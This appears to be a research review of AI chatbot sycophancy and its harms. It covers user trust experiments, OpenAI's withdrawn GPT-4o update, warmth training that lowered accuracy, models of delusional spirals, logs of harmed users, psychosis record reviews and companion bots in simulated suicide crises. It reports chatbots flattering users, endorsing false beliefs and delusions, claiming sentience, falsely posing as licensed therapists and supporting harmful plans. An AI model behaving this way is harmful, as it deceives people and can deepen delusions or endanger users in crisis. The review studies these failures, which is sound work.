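When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

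People also trusted the sycophantic model more. They rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with a similar question. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. The warm assistant in the Harborview experiment, which argued against its users, gained no such advantage.

Neither a neutral tone nor an honest AI label reduced a reply's influence. A warm, human-like reply changed people's judgments of the conflict no more than a machine-like one with the same message. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

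The experiments had no neutral group because the researchers found that readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. The study is strong evidence that siding with users wins their trust and hardens their position, but it measured only their intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they later apologized.

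### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had gone through much of this process. According to OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

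OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version without choosing it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the new version based on the test results. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the older version on Monday, which took about a day.

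OpenAI's A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as 9% to 15% better in quality, so a company that asks users which version they like can easily pick the more sycophantic one. The explanation for the shift comes from OpenAI itself and does not separate the effect of the new reward based on thumbs-up data from the effects of the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether that reward caused most of the shift or only some of it.

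OpenAI said it had not made personal advice a primary focus, and that far more people were asking ChatGPT for it than a year earlier. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when its metrics looked good. By October 2025, it had also added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence to its published safety results.

### Training for warmth alone

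A model can also become less accurate without anyone rating its replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models only to sound warmer and then tested their factual accuracy. The Oxford team first released the work in 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions not to change any facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen. They asked each warm model and its original the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

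The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and the gap varied with what the user added to the question.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
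| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the version trained to be warm says it is sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat. A summary on the Oxford Internet Institute's page for the paper gives a more dangerous case. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models will say the idea is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it could help.

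Any extra training can damage a model, so the team needed to show that warmth caused the extra errors. They rewrote the same conversations in a brief, direct, emotionless style and fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. If training on rewritten chats were the cause, these cold models should have got worse too. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warmth to 6.99 points.

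Standard tests would not have revealed the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on widely used tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. They still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in open conversation, especially when the user was sad or mistaken.

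The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) defined warmth broadly. Its rewriting instructions asked for the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", along with reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. A model trained this way may learn to validate the user's beliefs as well. The study is good evidence that this training reduces accuracy, but weaker evidence about friendliness in general. When Cheng and colleagues made a reply friendlier and kept its message the same, its effect on people's judgments did not change. The danger seems to be that training a model to sound caring also changes what it tells people.

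Some companies fine-tune a model to make a companion warm, while the writer of a role-play persona might only tell the model to be warm in its system prompt. Such prompting also tended to raise errors, but by less than fine-tuning and not in every test, so a persona that consists only of instructions may lose less accuracy than a fine-tuned companion. The largest increase from prompting was still serious, at 14 points for Qwen when the user held a mistaken belief.

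### Sycophancy in late 2026

All five models in the warmth study date from 2024. Tests of newer models have mostly measured how sycophantic they are as released, not after being trained to be warmer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing with something they should have questioned. The rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, depending on the model. The set included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four versions of Claude, and Claude models had the lowest rates.

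Every model got worse when given information about the user. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the person before the message, as a chatbot with a memory might, wrongful agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long personal conversation also raised agreement by about two points, even when it came from a different person. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered it.

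That result is a problem for companions, since remembering the user is much of their appeal. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. But developers of a companion app can choose where to put its notes about the user, and they have little reason to place them far from the message.

Users' openness to disagreement mattered even more. The models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. People who have already made up their minds therefore tend to hear less of what might change them than people who invite a second opinion. The test used invented users and messages designed to elicit agreement, so the percentages do not show how often models wrongly agree in ordinary use.

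*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which seven models were given the same false statement repeatedly within one conversation. The models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their replies, and some accepted it in one reply and rejected it in the next. Even a low rate could matter in a delusional spiral, where a user returns to the same false belief for weeks and may remember the one time the chatbot agreed.

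In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing its tests of the new model. Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, the company's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

It is no longer accurate to say that chatbots in general are highly sycophantic, because the best ones are now rarely sycophantic even in response to messages written to elicit it. This is less reassuring for people who use companion apps, because the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested are general-purpose. A companion's maker may have started with one of those models, or with an older, cheaper one, and then trained it to be more affectionate.

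### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Many people are both kind and truthful. A good nurse can tell a frightened patient that he is wrong about his medicine without making him feel stupid. A model could presumably learn this from people, so the trade-off between warmth and accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford found might only reflect a crude way of training. The researchers suggest rewarding both qualities together, or training on examples of warm disagreement from skilled therapists, but they call it an open question whether either method would preserve both.

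Some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results support the objection. Of the 20 values they used in training, only mentorship did not push wrongful agreement above the average for neutral training, perhaps because people expect a mentor to correct them. Training a model against empathy did not bring wrongful agreement below that average. These are single results with small differences, but they suggest that much depends on how developers define kindness, and that making a model colder does not dependably make it more honest.

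Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct repair. During training, a reply that agrees with a user's false belief would lose just enough points to stop such agreement from rising above its level before RLHF. They proved that this is the smallest change to the model that prevents the rise, so it should preserve as much as possible of what people like about the model. However, they have not trained a chatbot this way. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise agreement with a false belief, which is hard when a user only hints at the belief and the reply only half endorses it. A model that was already sycophantic before RLHF would stay so, because the deduction only stops agreement from rising.

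The released models give the best reason for optimism, because low rates like those of the Claude models would be hard to explain if every likeable chatbot had to be sycophantic. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not measure how warm the 14 models were, so the most accurate ones may be a little less warm. The increase in wet-blanket replies from Sonnet 5 may mean that warmth and accuracy still conflict, though much less than in the Oxford experiment. On balance, training for warmth alone seems to reduce accuracy, and careful developers can probably avoid most of that loss.

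Avoiding sycophancy takes effort that users may not reward. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like that in their study, which is cheap and widely available. Developers also have to test for sycophancy separately, since standard benchmarks are unlikely to detect it and users are unlikely to complain about it. If a company then chooses between two versions by user ratings, it may well release the more sycophantic one anyway.

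## How trust multiplies the harm of a bad answer

A wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it. Training for warmth raised errors by 7.4 points, and any of those extra errors could lead to a wrong dose or a needless quarrel if the user checks nothing, whereas a user who checked everything would lose little more than time.

### Four factors

A simple product gives the expected harm from a chatbot over some period:

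expected harm = occasions of use × chance of a bad answer × chance of acting on it unchecked × loss

The loss is the average damage when someone acts on a bad answer. Because the factors multiply, moderate rises in several of them can greatly increase the total. The table compares two imaginary users over a month. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the 7.4-percentage-point increase from the first error rate to the second, which comes from the Oxford warmth study.

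| | Wary user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions of use | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of a bad answer | 5% | 12.4% |
| Chance of acting on it unchecked | 20% | 60% |
| Bad answers acted on | 0.2 | about 4.5 |

The trusting user acts on about 22 times as many bad answers, even though no single factor more than triples. If she also asks the chatbot more serious questions, so that the average loss doubles, her expected harm is about 45 times as great.

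Most directly, trust leads people to ask a chatbot more questions and check fewer of its answers. It can also make each wrong answer more harmful, since people take more serious matters to someone they trust. The error rate can rise along with trust, although trust does not itself make the model less accurate. This can happen because agreeing with users wins their trust but makes answers worse, and because users who trust a chatbot tell it about their sadness and mistaken beliefs, which lead it to make more errors.

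Multiplying the average error rate by the average chance of acting unchecked may understate the problem. Suppose the wary user asks half of her 20 questions when calm, with a 2% error rate and a 10% chance of acting unchecked, and half when upset, with an 8% error rate and a 30% chance of acting unchecked. The averages are still 5% and 20%, but she now acts on 0.26 bad answers instead of 0.2. Real users may likewise check answers least when they are upset and the chatbot is most often wrong.

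The formula measures only harm, but more trust is often beneficial. It becomes harmful when trust grows and reliability doesn't. If acting on a right answer gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, acting without checking is beneficial on average whenever the error rate is below G/(G + L). At a 5% error rate, the loss must be less than 19 times the gain. That condition is easily met when choosing a film or rewording an email, but not when deciding whether chest pain can wait until Monday. When answers are reliable, a person who distrusts them all also loses out, by ignoring good advice or spending an evening confirming it.

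### Who checks

Users have the most direct control over whether they check an answer, and they vary widely in how much they check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants were free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

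Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, predicted checking better than anything about the answer did. So participants were not reserving their checks for the answers that needed them. Those who consulted a second AI tended to score higher, but those who used an ordinary web search did not.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style. This seems to conflict with the same team's Harborview experiment, where the plain assistant was the most persuasive, but the tasks differed. The Harborview assistant had to argue people out of a view, whereas this chatbot supplied a fact that most participants did not know. Participants also had little reason to be careful, since only ten pence was at stake on each question.

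In the survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of respondents said they always verify factual content from chatbots, and many described checking as a routine that had little to do with distrust. Even if they do, that habit offers less protection with personal advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice when the chatbot justifies it badly. So people do weigh the reasons they hear, but the chatbot determines which reasons they hear.

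### Trust in a Bayesian model

The four-factor formula treats each answer as a separate event, but in a delusional spiral, each answer leads to the next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this process with an imaginary ideal Bayesian, a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires when new evidence arrives.

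In the main example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and at first gives each possibility a 50% chance. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% convinced that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Since vaccines are safe, each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger. If they were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
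3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The chatbot in this model simply agrees with what she said last a fixed share of the time. It isn't designed to convince her of anything.

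How far the user's beliefs shift depends on what she thinks the chatbot is doing. The first user Chandra and colleagues simulated assumes that every reply is impartial, which is a pure case of competence trust.

In odds, a belief of 50% is 1 to 1 and a belief of 99% is 99 to 1. A report of danger has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each report of safety divides her odds by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, seeing 11 more reports of danger than of safety brings her odds to about 86 to 1. A difference of 12 brings them to about 130 to 1, which is past 99%.

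Suppose a user assumes that half the replies are sycophantic, and the chatbot agrees with her that vaccines are dangerous. A sycophantic reply would agree whether or not she was right, so she puts the chance of agreement at 4/5 if vaccines are dangerous (half of 1 plus half of 3/5) and at 7/10 if they are safe (half of 1 plus half of 2/5). Her odds rise by a factor of only 8/7, or about 1.14. She needs 35 agreeing messages to become more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

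| Share of replies she assumes are sycophantic | Each agreement multiplies her odds by | Agreements needed to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 12 |
| Half | 1.14 | 35 |
| Nine in ten | 1.02 | 219 |

A contradiction, by contrast, still divides her odds by 1.5 however suspicious she is, because only impartial replies ever contradict her. For the user who assumes that half the replies are sycophantic, one contradiction cancels about three agreements.

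### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false view.

Simulated users who trusted an impartial chatbot almost never spiralled. They spiralled significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and the rate rose to 50% when every reply was. Replies that are always sycophantic carry no information about vaccines, so each user becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to settle into early on. Half of the users therefore end up sure of the truth, but with no better grounds than the other half. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer of them, because it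 did not consistently reinforce her early mistakes.

In the simulations, stopping the chatbot from making things up lowered the rate, but not to that of an impartial chatbot, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which truths to report. A single piece of evidence about a safe vaccine points towards danger 40% of the time. With two pieces to choose from, the chatbot has at least one alarming fact 64% of the time. If a user keeps voicing her fear and the chatbot always picks a fact that supports it when it can, she will hear a true but frightening report in about two rounds out of three. If she takes those reports for a random sample, she will drift towards believing the vaccine is dangerous.

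The other remedy is to warn people. In the simulations, the informed user initially assumed that every level of sycophancy was equally likely, then estimated the real level from the replies. She spiralled far less often than an uninformed user. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Her rate fell again once sycophantic replies reached 60%, because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect.

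With the remedies combined, the informed user was more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder for her to detect. Another reason is that a true report deserves some weight, even from a flatterer. If she knows that the chatbot never lies and assumes that it chooses half its replies to please her, each agreement multiplies her odds by about 1.38, and she needs 15 agreements instead of 35.

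When a Bayesian with correct assumptions is 99% sure, she is right about 99% of the time. The informed user, who starts at even odds, becomes 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The rates near 50% are for the trusting user, who calculates perfectly but is badly wrong about her source. So the model gives a stronger case for calibrated trust than the paper's title suggests. But even a low rate can affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

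The model leaves out a lot. The user can consult only the chatbot, so she never finds disagreement by asking a relative or using a search engine. Every message counts as new and equally strong evidence, whereas a real chatbot may repeat one argument in ten different ways. The user also has no preference about which answer is true, and she never gets lonely or loses sleep.

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. That seems doubtful for the version of her who trusts the chatbot, because someone who half listens to a chatbot and forgets what it wrote is safer than someone who updates her beliefs perfectly from a false assumption. Suspicion can also fail in practice even where it works in the model. Eugene Torres, an accountant who used a chatbot for office tasks, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.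 He took more ketamine and cut off his family on its advice. At some point he began to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic, but he kept spiralling.

### Experiments that test the model's assumptions

People do sometimes behave like the trusting user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted a classic puzzle for 557 participants. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule behind them. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, and they guessed again after each one. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. A sequence like 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it can't reveal the mistake.

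| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Instructed to fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Instructed to break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. It told no lies, since every sequence obeyed the real rule, so this is a fair human counterpart to the truthful but selective chatbot. However, the five-point gain in confidence is small, and confirming examples mislead almost by design in this puzzle. People also gave up more often in the random group, where 16% never provided a final rating.

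A much broader experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and what the stock market would do. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

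The ordinary AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% expected the opposite. If people had taken the AI's advice at face value, they should have ended up further apart. The more sycophantic AI brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than deciding without a chat did.

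The most likely explanation is that people know chatbots flatter and discount the flattery, as the informed user does. People who used AI at least weekly moved furthest from their initial leanings, which suggests that they learn this from experience. They also found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic chatbot more highly, but the alternative was a chatbot that criticised its users. Perhaps people like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them.

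Ordinary sycophancy, then, probably does little harm on average in a short consultation about an impersonal decision, and the advice may even help. But an average over 1,500 people can hide a few who react very differently. The participants also discussed one decision at a time, with an AI that still raised some objections and that they had not grown attached to. Spirals happen to a small number of people over weeks or months, so studying them requires looking at those people's conversations.

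### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. One of the 19 users had died by suicide. Many participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and journalists referred others. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, but often covered only part of a user's history.

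The Stanford-led team read samples of every log and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. They then used a language model to apply the codes to all the messages. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 78% of a test sample, nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other, but reliability varied widely between codes.

Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The paper also gives a figure of over 70%, apparently an average that counts each user equally. Both figures are high partly because the team defined sycophancy broadly. One of the most common markers, found in 36% of chatbot messages, was restating what the user had said, which good listeners also do. Claims that the user or the conversation had grand significance are more telling, and they appeared in 37.5% of messages. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the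 kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. All the users came to treat the chatbot as a person and expressed affection or romantic interest. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do so within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. About half the logs featured a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a living version of a character in the story.

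A sample like this can show that such conversations happen, the order of events within them, and that chatbots take an active part in the delusion. It can't show how common spirals are, because the users volunteered after being harmed and the team set aside logs without signs of delusion. It also can't show that sycophancy caused the spirals. If chatbots praised contented users just as lavishly, praise would not explain why these 19 were harmed. Testing this would require logs from people who talked to the same models for as long and stayed well, which Moore and colleagues did not have. Even the link between romance and long conversations may not mean that romance prolongs them, since people who are already absorbed may be both more affectionate and slower to leave.

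*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a background rate, though for a different company's chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. An automated tool rated 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality. The tool rated only the potential for harm, but the team also found that some users had adopted, and then acted on, conspiracy theories that the AI confirmed.

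Users were at greater risk when they treated the AI as an authority, in some cases calling it "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions. This is consistent with trust multiplying harm, but it is only a correlation. A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to the rate per person, because the 19 users in the logs averaged about 250 conversations each.

The age of the models also matters. Where the team could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and readier to push back on Spiral-Bench, a test in which one language model plays a suggestible user for 20 turns. In the real logs, GPT-5 was still sycophantic and endorsed delusions, but there was too little data to compare the two models.

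### Which side drives a spiral

The chatbots seem to have influenced users' delusions, rather than merely echoing people who were already becoming deluded. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same 19 people's logs. It labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each message that did so raised the odds of another one later. A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which only users influenced chatbots.

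A delusional message from the user affected the chatbot strongly and immediately, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over a whole conversation, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion again. They raised the user's odds of endorsing one by a little under half. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the users' rate of 15.3%.

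The simulated chatbot that Chandra and colleagues built agrees with whatever the user has just said, so a user who voices a doubt gets support for the doubt. The real chatbots tended to stay consistent with what they had written before, so a user who began to doubt the theory might have found the chatbot still supporting it. Starting a new conversation could break this pattern if the app did not carry over memories from earlier ones, but nobody has tested that on these users.

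This is good evidence against a pure echo, but it doesn't prove causation. Mehta and colleagues looked at the order of messages, and a common influence could produce the pattern they found. For instance, a sleepless week might make a user write strange things for hours while the chatbot continued on the same subject. An experiment would settle the matter, but no ethics board would let researchers try to make people delusional.

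### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

Newspapers call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations and disordered thought as well as delusions, but many of the reported cases involve only delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) identifies three common themes: a spiritual awakening or mission, a belief that the AI is conscious or godlike, and a romantic attachment that the user thinks the AI returns. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the label groups people whose existing illness got worse with people whom a chatbot supposedly made ill, though the two groups may need different treatment.

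Doctors have long known that delusions reflect the technology of the day. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them through invisible wires. Unlike that imagined machine, a chatbot answers the person using it. It is still unclear whether a chatbot only gives a delusion its subject or also makes it stronger, and whether it can start one in somebody who was well.

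The largest American record review suggests that chatbots more often strengthen existing psychotic symptoms than set off new ones. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their symptoms worse. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and become the subject of the delusion in six. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

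Even so, 17 of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary things such as recipes. This difference doesn't show that chatbots made healthy people ill. Most of the 28 had already received outpatient treatment or psychiatric medication, and psychosis often develops gradually before anyone diagnoses it. A frightened person in that early stage may turn to a chatbot to make sense of what is happening. Bergson and colleagues conclude that the early phase may leave people especially open to harm, but say their design cannot establish causation.

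Researchers in Denmark found a similar pattern. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of records from nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, in which chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38, most often by worsening delusions. That is about 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish count used a broader definition of harm that also included mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Some other patients seemed to benefit from using chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study and had proposed in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, thinks there are many more cases of harm than the 38 found. He may be right, because both reviews could find only what a patient had mentioned and a clinician had written down.

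OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Bergson and colleagues say that this converges with their own estimate, but OpenAI's figure does little to show how often ChatGPT causes harm, because it counts everyone who seems unwell while using the product, whatever the cause. With hundreds of millions of users, many would be unwell in any week even if ChatGPT affected no one.

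Individual cases show how hard it is to separate the causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had brought on the episode, and his chatbot had then supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors' advice. A chatbot can do harm without starting the illness, since a patient who trusts it over a psychiatrist may refuse the treatment that would end the episode.

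Together, the logs, the timing of the messages and the clinicians' notes make it quite likely that chatbots worsen psychosis in people who are already ill or becoming ill. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* is more skeptical than most, concluding that the evidence so far cannot establish even that chatbots worsen psychosis, which is correct by the standard of a controlled trial. The case that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is much weaker, because it depends on a handful of patients and the accounts of people like Torres, who had no history of mental illness but whose vulnerability nobody had measured beforehand.

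The timing of the cases also doesn't establish whether sycophancy was a major cause. At Vanderbilt, clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 harmful interactions after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That would fit a model unusually prone to agree, but by then far more people were using chatbots and clinicians had begun to ask about them. A better test will come as patients move to newer models such as GPT-5.2, which challenges delusional claims more readily in simulations. If sycophancy was a major cause, new cases should become rarer relative to the number of chatbot users.

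## Relying on a character in a mental health crisis

Some people tell an AI character that they are thinking about suicide before they tell anyone else, and some never tell anyone else. Most bad answers waste a user's time, lose them money or cause a quarrel, but in a crisis a single bad reply could contribute to a death.

### Why a character may hear of it first

Many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear upsetting their family, losing other people's respect or going to hospital against their will. A chatbot seems to carry none of those risks, and it answers at any hour. The Glasgow participants confided in chatbots for similar reasons. Lonely children are more likely than others to take a problem to a chatbot first.

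People in the worst trouble may also be the least willing to seek help elsewhere, a pattern psychologists call help negation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this among people with severe symptoms. The paper also cites research in which people's intention to seek help from a chatbot had little connection with their intention to seek it from other people. So some of those who confide in a character probably never contact a doctor or crisis line. A good reply could help them a lot, but if the character replies badly, nobody else is there to correct it.

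### How a character can fail

Chatbots now recognise an open statement of suicidal intent fairly reliably, but people often speak indirectly. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested eight therapy bots and two companion bots with six harmful plans from fictional teenagers. All ten responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a depressed girl proposed joining her AI friends "in eternity", three supported the idea, including both companions. Overall, the companions endorsed 58% of the plans and the therapy bots 25%, though two companions are too few to support general claims about companions.

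Role-play makes indirect signs of a crisis harder to recognize. In a fantasy story, a user's wish to leave this world may be part of the plot, and the model is instructed to respond within the story. Breaking character would interrupt what the user came for, so a company that sells immersion has a commercial reason not to make its characters do so too readily.

A model can also recognize that a user is in crisis and make things worse by agreeing with them. A good listener accepts how someone feels, but a sycophantic model may also accept what the person believes, for instance that their family would be better off without them. Suicidal people are often both sad and mistaken, and the Oxford models trained for warmth made the most extra errors when users were either.

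A character that presents itself as the one who really understands, or doesn't question a user's refusal of help, gives the user less reason to talk to anyone else. This is more common than telling the user outright to keep quiet, which few characters do.

Some characters claim to be therapists. A language model playing a therapist will tend to say yes when a user asks if it is qualified, because a therapist in a dialogue would say yes. In 2025 the journalist Samantha Cole reported for 404 Media that user-made chatbots on Instagram said they were licensed therapists and gave made-up licence numbers. Such claims make users trust a character's competence more without improving its replies. They also mislead users about who is responsible for them, since a real therapist answers to a licensing board and usually has a duty to act when a patient's life is in danger.

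### Companion apps and general assistants in simulated crises

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026), from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, is the broadest recent comparison. Between May and July 2026, a language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly person, each in one version with suicidal thoughts and another with a suicide plan. These simulated users held 960 conversations of 20 turns with Replika, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and a therapist) and four general assistants. A second model marked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as playing down the danger, validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

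| System | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Replika and the Character.AI characters | 12.0–17.4 | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 (worked out from the group average) | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% |

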